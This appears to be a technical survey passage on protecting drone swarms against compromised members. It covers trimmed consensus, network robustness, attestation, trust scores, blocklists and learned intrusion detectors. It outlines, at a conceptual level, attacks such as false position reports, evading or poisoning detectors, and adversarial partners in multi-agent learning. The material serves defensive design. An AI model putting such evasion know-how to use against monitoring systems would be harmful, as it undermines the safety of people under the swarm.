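The difference grows with each round. If the compromised drone keeps sending 90 metres, plain averaging brings the honest drones to 85.7 metres after ten rounds, or two seconds at five messages a second. Under W-MSR, the honest drones settle at 51 metres.

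The false value cannot pull the honest drones out of the range of honest values. To see why, suppose an honest drone kept a value higher than every honest one. That value must have come from a compromised drone, and so must the $F$ values the honest drone discarded, which were at least as high. That would make $F+1$ compromised drones, one more than the design allows.

### What trimming gives up

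The argument fails if more than $F$ drones are compromised. If the neighbours had sent 48, 51, 90 and 90, the drone would have discarded only one 90 and arrived at 63.7 metres. Each compromised identity on the network counts separately, so an attacker who holds three drones' keys counts as three compromised drones.

A compromised drone can still influence the result within the range of the honest drones' proposals. Had it sent 10 instead of 90, the honest drones would have settled at about 49.7 metres rather than 51. LeBlanc and colleagues note that one malicious member of a simulated 14-member network could choose any value within that range. This is harmless if every honest proposal lies between 48 and 52 metres, but dangerous if the proposals run from 30 to 80 metres and there is a 40-metre mast in the area.

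Trimming also discarded a true value, 48. If the drones were agreeing on the lowest safe height and only one had seen the mast, trimming would discard the only report that accounted for it. For safety limits like this, the drones should use the most cautious credible report, even though a compromised drone could then make them fly higher than necessary.

### How well connected the swarm must be

Discarding values can leave the drones with too little information to agree. For example, the ten drones might be split into two groups of five, with one group starting at 40 metres and the other at 60. Each drone receives values from the other four in its group and from one drone in the other group. With $F=1$, every drone discards the single value from outside its group because it is extreme, so the groups never agree, even though no drone is lying.

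LeBlanc and colleagues constructed networks like this one to show that connectivity, the usual measure, is inadequate. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose loss would split the network, which is five here. In a simulation in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025), W-MSR also prevented agreement without an attack.

The algorithm depends on a property called network robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two groups of drones with no member in common, at least one group contains a drone that hears $r$ or more drones outside its own group. The two groups of five form a network that is only 1-robust, because each drone hears just one drone outside its group.

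The measure matters because a group stuck on its own value can change only if at least one member accepts a value from outside. That member may discard $F$ outside values, so it must receive at least $F+1$ to keep one. If $F$ of the outsiders may be compromised, it must receive at least $2F+1$ to be certain of keeping an honest one.

One condition uses a finer version of the measure. A network is $(r,s)$-robust if, for any two groups with no drones in common, either every member of one group hears from at least $r$ drones outside its own group, or at least $s$ members of the two groups combined do.

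| Compromised drones | Condition for agreement under W-MSR |
|---|---|
| At most $F$ in the swarm, each sending everyone the same value | The network must be $(F+1,F+1)$-robust, and this is enough |
| At most $F$ among any other drone's neighbours, each sending everyone the same value | A $(2F+1)$-robust network is enough; the network must be at least $(F+1)$-robust |
| At most $F$ in the swarm, or among any honest drone's neighbours, sending different values to different drones | The honest drones alone must form an $(F+1)$-robust network, and this is enough |

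These conditions come from LeBlanc and colleagues, who assume a network that doesn't change. They state the last condition for the honest drones only, but *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) states it for the whole network. This looser version is not safe. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a 2-robust network in which compromised members block agreement, although no other member has more than one of them as a neighbour. When $F=1$, an engineer who doesn't know which drones will be compromised can require the whole network to be 3-robust, which guarantees that the honest part is 2-robust.

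### Why a 3-robust network needs five members

Four drones cannot form a 3-robust network, even if every drone can hear all the others. If they are split into two pairs, each drone has only two others outside its pair, so none can hear three outsiders. With five drones, the most even split is two and three, and a drone in the smaller group can hear three outsiders.

A network of $n$ members can be at most $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust ($n/2$ rounded up). A $(2F+1)$-robust network therefore needs at least $4F+1$ members, which means five to tolerate one compromised drone and nine to tolerate two. The ten drones over the flood could be at most 5-robust, which is enough to tolerate two compromised drones.

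A network needs at least five drones to be 3-robust, but four can be enough to tolerate one compromised drone. If all four hear one another and one is Byzantine, the other three still form a 2-robust network and can agree. The stronger condition, 3-robustness, has the advantage of also covering networks with missing links.

However, a group of five drones can't lose many links and remain 3-robust. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) proves that an $r$-robust network needs at least $3r(r-1)/2$ links. That is nine of the ten possible links among five drones for $r=3$, and 30 of the 45 possible links among ten drones for $r=5$.

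LeBlanc and colleagues proved that a 3-robust network stays 3-robust if each new member receives messages from at least three existing ones. For example, adding five drones with three links each to a 3-robust core of five drones with nine links makes a 3-robust swarm of ten with 24 links. LeBlanc and colleagues also proved that if every drone loses up to $k$ of its incoming links, robustness falls by at most $k$. If radios are unreliable and a swarm must stay 3-robust after each drone loses one link, it should therefore start out 4-robust.

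Verifying a given network is harder, because the definition covers every pair of separate groups of drones. Ten drones give 28,501 pairs, which a small computer can check quickly, but 50 drones give about $3.6\times10^{23}$. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) notes that the problem is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every large network. Lee and Panagou avoid this check by designing networks that use as few links as possible and whose robustness they can prove in advance.

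### Keeping the network robust in flight

Drones that search separate cells gain and lose radio links as they move. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest members still agree if the network repeatedly regains the required robustness, with a limit on the time between recoveries. In their simulation, the 14-member network had all its links in one round out of ten and lost about half of them in the rest. The honest members still agreed, but more slowly. In a swarm, this delay means that the drones spend longer flying on different values.

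Several research groups have built controllers that move the drones so as to keep enough links. Negash and Choi (2020), in *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs*, use algebraic connectivity, written $\lambda_2$, a number calculated from the pattern of links that rises as the network becomes better connected. They show that W-MSR is safe if

$$\lambda_2>4F$$

This is much quicker to compute than robustness but stricter than necessary. Five drones with nine of their ten possible links are 3-robust, which is enough for $F=1$, but they fail the test because their $\lambda_2$ is 3 and it must be more than 4. A drone also can't calculate $\lambda_2$ from its own links. Negash and Choi have each drone estimate it by exchanging messages with its neighbours, but those messages may also be false.

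A simpler rule in Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, needs only a count of neighbours. If at most $F$ members are malicious, W-MSR works as long as every honest robot has at least

$$F+\left\lfloor\frac n2\right\rfloor$$

neighbours, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten drones and one of them malicious, each honest drone must stay in radio range of six others.

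The controller enforces this with a control barrier function. Such a function, $h$, is positive while a requirement holds and zero at the limit. The controller chooses the command closest to the one the mission calls for, subject to

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant in the simplest version. Let $h$ be a drone's clearance from its neighbour, with $\alpha=0.5$ per second. At 4 metres, the clearance may shrink by up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre, it may shrink by only half a metre per second, so it never reaches zero. Lee and Panagou apply the same principle to the number of neighbours, which they replace with a smooth approximation, and to collisions between robots.

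Their tests were simulations. They assume that malicious drones send false data but otherwise fly like the rest, and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden would behave this way. An attacker who no longer cares about hiding could fly a drone into its neighbours, but they leave that case to future work.

*Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) describes a related controller for networks in which some robots are leaders that supply a reference value and the others follow. The network must be strongly $r$-robust, which is fairly easy to check. The check marks the leaders, then repeatedly marks any follower that receives messages from at least $r$ marked robots. If every follower is eventually marked, the network is strongly $r$-robust. Tolerating one malicious neighbour requires $r=3$, and therefore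 at least three leaders, because the first follower to be marked can only be receiving from marked robots that are leaders. The controller has flown on eight small Crazyflie drones, in a hardware experiment listed in *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Its calculation uses the positions of all the robots, so a false position could make a network look more robust than it is.

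These controllers conflict with the remedy for the first failure because they keep drones within range of one another, whereas the SwarmFuzz results support wide spacing. A longer radio range eases the conflict because it lets a drone receive signals from six others without flying close to them.

### Relaying messages

When drones can't move closer together, they can relay one another's messages. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (Yuan and Ishii, 2025) gives an example of a small network that doesn't meet the condition for tolerating one Byzantine neighbour. The network could meet it by adding four links, or by keeping the same links and letting every message travel two hops instead of one.

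Relays complicate the trimming because a compromised drone can alter the messages it passes on. Suppose drone 2 receives three suspiciously high values by different routes, all of which run through drone 7. Drone 7 alone could have falsified all three, so they should count as only one suspect. In Yuan and Ishii's method, each drone therefore finds the smallest set of drones that could have altered a given set of messages, and discards the most extreme messages that $F$ drones could have altered.

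The method also lets followers track a leader's changing value to within a known error, if the value changes no faster than a known limit. That suits a moving swarm better than agreement on a fixed number, but it requires more assumptions. The main result requires a trustworthy leader whose immediate followers can identify it. The limit of $F$ compromised drones applies to all drones within relay range, not just direct neighbours, and each drone must know the network's layout over that range. Relaying also uses radio time, which a swarm sending positions five times a second may not have to spare. The evidence is a proof and numerical examples.

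### Agreeing on a place

So far the drones have been agreeing on a single number, but a meeting point has two coordinates, and trimming each one separately can produce a place that no honest drone would accept. Suppose three honest drones propose points along a straight dyke, at (0,100), (50,50) and (100,0), in metres. A compromised drone sends (0,0), and $F=1$. For the first coordinate, the drone at (50,50) discards 100 and one of the two zeros, then averages 50 and 0 to get 25. The same steps give 25 for the second coordinate. The point (25,25) is about 35 metres from the dyke, over the water, although each coordinate is within the range the honest drones proposed.

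*Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* (Wang, Mou and Sundaram, 2022) gives a method that keeps the result among the honest drones' points, in this case on the dyke, but it requires more neighbours. If $\kappa$ neighbours are compromised and each value has $m$ dimensions, a drone needs at least $(m+1)\kappa+2$ values, counting its own. With one compromised neighbour, it needs five values for a point on a map and six for a point in the air. With two, it needs ten for a point in the air, so every drone in the flood swarm would have to hear all the others.

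### Trimming and the first failure

A drone with a spoofed receiver looks much like a malicious one to its neighbours, since it sends them all the same false position. Yao and colleagues say that designs based on Byzantine consensus do not help, because every drone receives the same false position and the swarm has already agreed on it. That rules out methods that look for contradictory messages. W-MSR doesn't need a contradiction, so a separate test is needed to find out whether its trimming would have kept drone 5 off the tower.

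Drones in a formation have different positions by design, so they must allow for this before they trim. Liao and colleagues describe a version in which each drone subtracts its assigned place in the formation from its position. The result is the formation's reference point as implied by that drone's report, and it would be the same for every drone in a perfect formation.

Suppose drone 5 calculates a value of 50 metres for itself along one axis and 44, 47, 53 and 55 metres for its neighbours, which is an ordinary spread in wind. The value for the neighbour at 47 then shifts falsely to the right. The table shows the average that drone 5 would steer by, with and without trimming, for $F=1$.

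| False shift | Plain average | Average after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 m | 50.0 m |
| 5 m | 50.8 m | 51.7 m |
| 10 m | 51.8 m | 52.7 m |
| 40 m | 57.8 m | 52.7 m |

Trimming works well against the 40-metre shift, which then moves the average by 2.7 metres instead of 8. It does slightly worse than plain averaging against the smaller shifts used in SwarmFuzz. The 5-metre shift turns 47 into 52, which is not extreme, so drone 5 keeps the false value, and it counts for a third of the average instead of a fifth. The 10-metre shift turns 47 into 57, which drone 5 discards. But drone 5 then keeps the 55 it would otherwise have discarded, so the average still moves. Other starting values would give other figures, but in general an error no larger than the ordinary spread can pass as an ordinary value.

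Every result lies between 44 and 55, the range of the true values, as W-MSR guarantees. But W-MSR does not guarantee that the drones will avoid the tower. If 50 metres leads past the tower and 52.7 metres leads into it, drone 5 still crashes. Yao and colleagues did not run their two rules with trimming, so it is unknown how often trimming would help in their missions.

The separation term should not use trimming. If a gust blew a neighbour 15 metres out of place towards drone 5, that neighbour's position would be the most extreme value on the list, and drone 5 would discard the position of the aircraft it most needs to avoid. The separation term should therefore use every reported position. If the drone has a sensor that measures distance directly, it should rely on that measurement when it disagrees with a reported position.

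## Detecting and excluding a compromised drone

Discarding extreme values lets a swarm tolerate a few compromised drones without identifying them. But a compromised drone then stays in the search and can keep reporting occupied cells as empty. To prevent this, the swarm has to identify the compromised drone and stop relying on it.

A drone normally proves its identity with a key when it joins the network, for example by signing a random number that the ground station has just sent. The signature proves only that the drone could use the key at that moment. Wang and colleagues note that existing schemes mostly check identity once, at first access. This check doesn't detect a drone that an attacker captures or infects later, or one that behaves well until the other drones trust it.

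### Proving which software a drone runs

A key is safer in a dedicated chip than in a file. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known type of chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which holds a unique key that an operator cannot extract. A thief who copies drone 4's storage does not get this key, but malware on the drone may still be able to make the chip sign messages.

The chip also supports remote attestation, in which a device proves to a verifier which software it runs. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, and the device returns an authenticated record of its software. To build the record, the TPM takes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each measured file and combines it with the value $r$ already in a register:

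$$r_{\text{new}}=H(r_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\text{hash of the file})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean the two values are joined end to end. Software can extend or reset the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value, so loading genuine files afterwards cannot conceal an altered program. The record covers only the files the designer chose to measure, which should include the person detector's model file.

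*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists several ways to defeat attestation. An attacker might replay an old valid answer, bypass the start-up check that admits only signed software, or compromise the verifier. A fresh challenge prevents the replay but not the other two attacks.

A drone that passes a check before take-off may still be infected ten minutes later, and repeating the check shortens this gap but does not close it. The TPM can help by sealing a secret, which it releases only if the registers hold the expected values. In the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, a device needs such a secret to compute its next session key, so it cannot get a new key if its measured software has changed.

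Attestation also misses attacks that run genuine instructions in the wrong order, because the stored code does not change. A drone with a spoofed receiver still passes because its software is unaltered.

Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier scheme for detecting physical capture, in which devices regularly send their neighbours a short "heartbeat" message. Tampering with hardware takes time, so the neighbours report any device that stays silent too long. A drone flying over a flood may also fall silent because of jamming or because a building blocks its signal. The swarm should therefore require a silent drone to pass attestation before it rejoins, rather than treat the silence as proof of capture.

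Large swarms can combine many drones' answers into a single message no longer than one answer. There is little reason to do this with ten drones, and separate answers show which drone failed.

### Judging a drone by its behaviour

A compromised drone may be detectable from how it flies. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts a drone's next state from its current state and commands. It averages the prediction errors over a short window and raises an alarm when the average is unusually high. In a simulation with PX4 software, the monitor detected a slowly growing motion-sensor error after about 12 seconds, while a detector that waited for a clear tracking error took about 40. Because the monitor relies on the drone's own telemetry, malware that fakes physically plausible telemetry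 could evade it.

Wang and colleagues propose testing drones deliberately. The swarm's manager mixes small probing tasks, such as flying quickly to a given point, with the real ones. It measures how long the drone takes and how close it gets, then updates the probability $q$ that the drone is compromised using Bayes' rule. After a failed probe, the new probability is

$$q'=\frac{q\,f_{\text c}}{q\,f_{\text c}+(1-q)\,f_{\text h}}$$

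where $f_{\text c}$ and $f_{\text h}$ are the chances that a compromised and an honest drone fail. Take invented values of $q=0.05$, $f_{\text c}=0.4$ and $f_{\text h}=0.1$, the last because of wind. One failure raises the probability to 17 per cent, two to 46 and three to 77. Five passes in a row lower it from 5 per cent to 0.7.

The manager admits drones with high trust, rejects those with low trust and refers uncertain cases to the drone's neighbours, which score it on their past dealings with it. Good behaviour builds trust, but old evidence gradually loses weight, and bad behaviour carries an extra "betrayal" penalty.

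A simplified trust score shows why decay and the penalty matter. The score is $(g+1)/(g+b+2)$, where $g$ and $b$ are running totals of good and bad interactions. The table shows this score for a drone that behaves well 100 times and then starts behaving badly. With decay, both totals shrink by a tenth before each new interaction. With the penalty, each bad interaction counts as five.

| Rule | After 100 good interactions | After 1 bad one | After 10 bad ones |
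|---|---|---|---|
| Plain totals | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Decay | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Decay and penalty | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

If a trust score simply totals a drone's past behavior, a compromised drone's earlier good record can keep its score high for a long time. Adding a penalty for bad behavior fixes this, but it also sharply lowers an uncompromised drone's score after a single gust of wind.

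The probes depend on Wang and colleagues' questionable assumption that compromised drones will save energy for later attacks and therefore perform tasks slowly or inaccurately. A drone working for the looters could fly every probe perfectly and lie only about their four cells, and each probe it passed would make it look more honest. A better probe for the flood search would send a drone over a cell where the operator has placed a dummy, to see whether the drone reports it. Wang and colleagues report defence costs from their simulation but no detection rate, so the simulation doesn't show how well the trust scheme works.

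*Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) reports a simulation of 100 drones in which a reputation score based on good and bad behaviour identified about 80 per cent of the malicious drones. These drones dropped messages or broke the rules for sharing the radio channel. The share of messages delivered still fell from 92 per cent without an attack to 70 per cent with one.

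Combining different kinds of evidence makes evasion harder. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) simulated a taxi fleet in which compromised vehicles gave false positions to win jobs and then did not do them. The attackers could keep their position errors small, but the monitor also counted missed pickups. It classified a vehicle as adversarial if either kind of evidence was strong enough, and as cooperative only if both were favourable. The rest were classified as suspects and stayed in the plan while evidence accumulated.

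This method is harder to apply to the flood search. If drone 4 falsely reports a cell as searched, the task looks complete and the drone's score would improve, whereas a taxi passenger left at the kerb is obvious. The position check also needs an independent reference, for which the simulation used the vehicles' true positions.

### Blocking drones on the strength of accusations

Without a trusted manager, the drones have to decide among themselves which ones to exclude. If a single accusation were enough to exclude a drone, one compromised drone could remove all the others. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, limit this damage with a method that blocks drones in pairs.

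Each robot signs its accusations, and the others pass them on until all the honest robots have the same list. The method assumes that honest robots never make a false accusation, so if robot A accuses robot B, at least one of them is compromised. Every robot then runs the same algorithm to find the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both robots in each of those accusations.

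Suppose drone 4 is compromised. Drones 3, 5 and 7 accuse it, and it accuses all nine others. Every accusation involves drone 4, so the set can contain only one pair, and the swarm blocks drone 4 and one honest drone. In general, the number of honest drones blocked can't exceed the number of compromised ones, however many false accusations they make. The method is guaranteed to block every compromised drone only if accusations link each group of compromised drones to at least as many honest drones.

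An honest robot on the blocklist continues to move with the group and relay messages, but the others ignore its observations.

Unlike W-MSR, the trimming method described earlier, the blocklist does not require the designer to choose in advance how many compromised robots to tolerate. Wardega and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of 200 honest and 100 compromised ground robots following a moving target. When W-MSR was set to tolerate 100 attackers, news of the target's position could not spread. When it was set to tolerate 15, some robots followed the target, but the false reports continued to influence the group. The blocklist removed all 100 attackers, but they could mislead the group until then. The paper gives two figures for how long the removal took, about 200 and about 400 time steps.

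The assumption about honest accusations is hard to satisfy in the air. If spoofing shifts drone 3's position, its distance checks will wrongly flag honest neighbours. If drone 3 then accused drone 5, both honest drones would be blocked, and five such pairs would block the whole swarm. Even a direct observation can mislead, since a survivor may walk into a cell after drone 4 correctly reported it empty. A drone should therefore base accusations on physical impossibilities, such as another drone being in two places at once, and should make none when it doubts its own position. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work.

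The method also depends on a central authority issuing one identity per robot, because an attacker who could invent identities could also invent accusers.

### When honest drones copy a lie

Reputation systems often lower their trust in a drone when its reports differ from the group's. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when honest drones adjust their reports to match their neighbours'.

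In their model, each drone answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a target is present, and its sensor is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. An honest drone either reports what it sensed or reports the opposite. In each round, a randomly chosen honest drone drops its current strategy and copies a neighbour's, with a preference for strategies that bring agreement. Compromised drones reverse their reports with probability $P_{\text a}$. If there are $\beta$ compromised drones for every honest one, the share of honest drones giving reversed reports settles at approximately

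$$p=\frac{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1+\beta)+(1-2\varepsilon)^2\beta P_{\text a}}{(1+\beta)-(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

This share exceeds one half whenever $P_{\text a}$ does, regardless of the sensor error or the number of attackers. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one compromised drone for every two honest ones and $P_{\text a}=0.8$, the share is about 61 per cent.

Ren and colleagues simulated 500 drones, each with ten neighbours, and repeated each experiment 40 times. When attackers reversed 30 per cent of their reports, all the methods for combining reports were more than 99 per cent accurate. When attackers reversed 80 per cent and there was one attacker for every two honest drones, majority voting was right 0.13 per cent of the time and two reputation methods about 0.2 per cent. They failed within about two rounds. Once most reports were false, the reputation methods rewarded drones that agreed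 with the false majority and penalised those that reported correctly.

The team's own method was 99.95 per cent accurate under the same attack. It predicts how far the false reports have spread and interprets each report accordingly, so it can conclude that the majority is wrong. It needs estimates of $\beta$ and $P_{\text a}$ to do this. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when both estimates were off by 20 per cent, but an error of that size would still leave the estimate for an attacker who reverses 80 per cent of reports above half. A harder test would be to set the estimates for a weak attack and then run a strong one.

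The model's copying rule is a serious weakness even without attackers. With no attackers, $\beta=0$ and the formula gives $p=0.5$, so half of the honest drones end up reversing their reports. Ren and colleagues say this result is specific to imitation and does not apply to every consensus method. For the flood search, the simplest protection is to have every drone send its original detection to the ground station before it learns what the others reported.

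### Learned intrusion detectors

A trained intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack in data that the swarm already produces. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that small checks on each drone compare its motion and navigation data, that nearby computers analyse richer data such as video, and that the ground station look for patterns across the fleet.

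Graph neural networks suit swarms because they use the relations between drones as well as each drone's own data. Each drone is a node in the graph, and each radio link is an edge. The neural network repeatedly combines a node's measurements with those of its neighbours, then scores the node. A message delay that looks normal on its own may then stand out because the drone's neighbours have much shorter delays. *Graph neural networks at war* (2026) cites uses of such networks to detect satellite spoofing in swarms and malicious network traffic. *TGTV* (2026) applies the idea to drone telemetry. It combines patterns over time with a graph of relations between measurements, and recalculates part of that graph for each time window.

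Published detection accuracies are often close to perfect. In *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks*, Gharami and Moni (2025) trained one detector on four datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV-IDS | Wi-Fi traffic of three consumer drone models | 98,736 | 99.99% |
| UKM-IDS | Ordinary computer-network traffic, with attacks | 12,887 | 99.5% |
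| TLM | Simulated faults in one quadcopter | 12,254 | 96.9% |
| Cyber-Physical | One model of small drone, with replayed messages and denial of service | 33,102 | 98.1% |

The study treats each dataset as if it came from a separate swarm, although none was recorded from a swarm. The abnormal samples in TLM are failures of engines, sensors and radio control, not attacks. Gharami and Moni trained the detector on 80 per cent of each dataset, tested it on the other 20, and gave each dataset its own input and output layers. The results therefore do not show how the detector would perform on a swarm that was not in its training data.

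The way a dataset is split can also inflate a detector's measured accuracy. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a paper on identifying drones by their radio signals, explains that researchers often cut a few long recordings into many short pieces. If pieces of one recording end up in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising the recording rather than the drone. A system advertised as 99 per cent accurate may then perform little better than chance somewhere new.

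Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small intrusion detection models on traffic from one network of industrial devices, then tested them unchanged on two others (*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*). They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks detected) and has a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.97 on the original network to 0.18–0.28 on the second and 0.09–0.13 on the third.

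On the third network, 7.3 per cent of the traffic was malicious and the models' precision was 5 to 7 per cent. A program that flagged everything would have been at least as precise. The models had learned a shortcut, relying mainly on broad categories of network port. The decision tree's most influential category appeared in 40.5 per cent of attack traffic in the training data but in less than half a per cent on either new network. Extra training on the second network helped only some models. The decision tree's score rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after 14,805 labelled local samples, while one neural network never improved.

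These were industrial networks, and the models could use only the few features common to all three, so the drop for drones may be smaller. Still, a swarm with a new radio, autopilot version or formation is also a new network to the detector. The operator should record normal flights of the actual swarm and test the detector on whole flights that were not in its training data.

The detector is itself an AI component that an attacker can target. When Hakim and colleagues altered 100 test samples to evade each model, accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to 6 per cent for two models and to roughly half for the other two. A model's performance on new networks did not predict how well it resisted evasion. *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks* (2025) addresses evasion of drone intrusion detectors specifically. *Graph neural networks at war* also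 mentions label-flipping, in which an attacker marks malicious training examples as normal or normal ones as malicious. If the detector can exclude drones by itself, an attacker may prefer to frame an honest drone, which removes that drone from the search without the attacker having to break into it.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sounds reliable. Suppose it checks each of the ten drones once a second for 100 flying hours:

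$$10\times3{,}600\times100=3{,}600{,}000\text{ checks}$$

Suppose a detector checks each of ten drones once per second for 100 hours. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it raises about 3,600 false alarms during normal flight. If one attack affects one drone for 60 seconds and the detector catches it in 95 per cent of checks, it raises 57 true alarms, so only about 1.6 per cent of all alarms are real. Automatically excluding a drone at every alarm would wrongly exclude one every 100 seconds on average.

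For one false alarm in 100 hours, the rate per check would have to be about 0.00003 per cent. Even if checks were independent, a ten-drone swarm would have to fly for about 300 hours without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

Requiring three alarms in a row seems to solve the problem. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion, which gives 0.0036 expected cases in 100 hours. The attack would almost certainly still trigger the rule, usually within its first three seconds.

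But false alarms are rarely independent, because a gust or a weak radio link can last for many checks. If the 3,600 false alarms came in ten-second runs, there would be 360 runs, and each would trigger the three-alarm rule. The operator would face a false case every 17 minutes. An attacker who knew the rule could also avoid triggering it by misbehaving for only two seconds at a time.

A better rule is to require alarms that are unlikely to share a cause. A distance measured by two neighbours and a failed attestation are together much stronger evidence than three readings of the same signal. Khanfor and colleagues likewise recommend that drones check one another's alarms in crowded airspace. But waiting for confirmation is risky, because some of the collisions that SwarmFuzz found needed a false position lasting little more than a second. The swarm therefore has to widen its spacing at the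 first alarm and decide on exclusion later.

### What exclusion costs

Suppose the flood area has 200 cells, 20 for each drone, and the operator excludes drone 4 halfway through. The other nine drones have 90 of their own cells left. They must also search drone 4's ten remaining cells and repeat the ten it has already reported, since those reports are no longer reliable. Each drone has about 12.2 cells to search instead of ten, or 22 per cent more work. If the blocklist method also blocks an honest drone, the remaining eight drones share 120 cells and each has 50 per cent more work, which some may not have enough battery left to finish.

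Excluding a drone also removes its radio links, so a swarm that could only just tolerate one drone sending false reports may no longer tolerate another. The other drones should stop using the excluded drone's reports, but it is still in the air, so they should keep avoiding it, preferably by measuring their distance from it themselves.

These costs justify a graded response, which several of the schemes already allow. Francos and colleagues keep suspected drones in the plan, and *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Position Refinement for Multi-UAV Systems* (2026) lets a swarm limit a neighbour's influence, rather than exclude it, when its reported position disagrees with measured distances.

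| Evidence | Response | Cost if the drone is honest |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | Add spacing; have another drone check its latest cell | A little time and battery |
| Repeated alarms of one kind | Limit the weight of its reports; give it no critical tasks | Slower search |
| Independent evidence of two kinds | Ignore its reports; search its cells again | 22 per cent more work for the others in the example above |
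| Failed attestation, confirmed by a second attempt | Withdraw its keys and send it to a landing place chosen in advance | Loss of the drone for the rest of the flight |

The operator should command drone 4 to land before the swarm withdraws its keys, because it may no longer accept the command afterwards. If the drone really is compromised, it may ignore the command anyway, and the others will have to keep clear of it until its battery runs out.

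## Securing learned coordination policies and their training data

When drones steer by separation and cohesion formulas, an engineer can calculate how far one false position will push a neighbour off course, but with a learned coordination policy the engineer has to test for this. An attacker can also alter the policy's training and change how every drone flies months later. The flood search doesn't need a learned policy. Learned policies are more attractive for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as several drones cornering a moving target.

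### How drones learn to work together

The usual training method is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several drones learn by trial and error in a simulator. At every step, each drone gets an observation, made up of its own sensor readings and the messages it receives. The policy turns the observation into an action, and the simulator scores the result with a number called the reward. The drones normally share one reward, so training favors actions that help the group.

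In *AT-Drone*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) set up a pursuit task of this kind. Each drone observes the direction and distance of its teammates, the nearest obstacle and any targets it can detect, and chooses how to change its heading. The reward rises when the drones catch or get closer to a target, and falls when they fly too close to an obstacle or each other.

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward

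$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as one now.

The drones train together in a simulator, where the software can use information that no drone would have in flight, such as every drone's true position. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and training shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. The critic is not needed in flight, when each drone runs its own copy of the policy on its own observations.

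### Unfamiliar and hostile partners

Training corrects a policy only in the situations it includes. If two drones that meet head-on in the simulator always both turn right, the policy never has to learn how to avoid a partner that turns left. If all its partners cooperate, it is also never trained against one that blocks a gap or flies straight at it.

Even partners that are not malicious can cause problems if they are unfamiliar. In simulation, Li, Chen and colleagues paired drones that used learned policies with partners they had not trained with. Some policies had trained by self-play, with versions of themselves, and others with a varied population of policies. A third method, HOLA-Drone V2, searches for the partners a policy works with worst and trains the policy with them. The table gives the percentage collision rates.

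| Course and partners | Self-play | Varied population | Hardest partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three obstacles, partners that chase the nearest target | 32.4 | 25.6 | 22.3 |
| Three obstacles, mixed partners | 31.6 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Five obstacles and a third target, partners that chase the nearest target | 62.8 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Five obstacles and a third target, mixed partners | 55.6 | 41.6 | 38.4 |

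Varied training usually helped, but not on the hardest course with partners that simply chased the nearest target. All these collision rates would be unacceptable over a town. The team also flew small Crazyflie drones indoors, in a 3.6 by 5 metre area where an external system tracked their positions. Those flights show that the policies run on real aircraft, but the collision rates come from simulation.

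A compromised partner is worse because an attacker can choose its behaviour to do damage. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) points out that such a partner keeps acting and appears functional. The idea goes back to 2019 experiments with two-player games, in which an opponent learned moves that made a trained player fail without tampering with its software or sensors.

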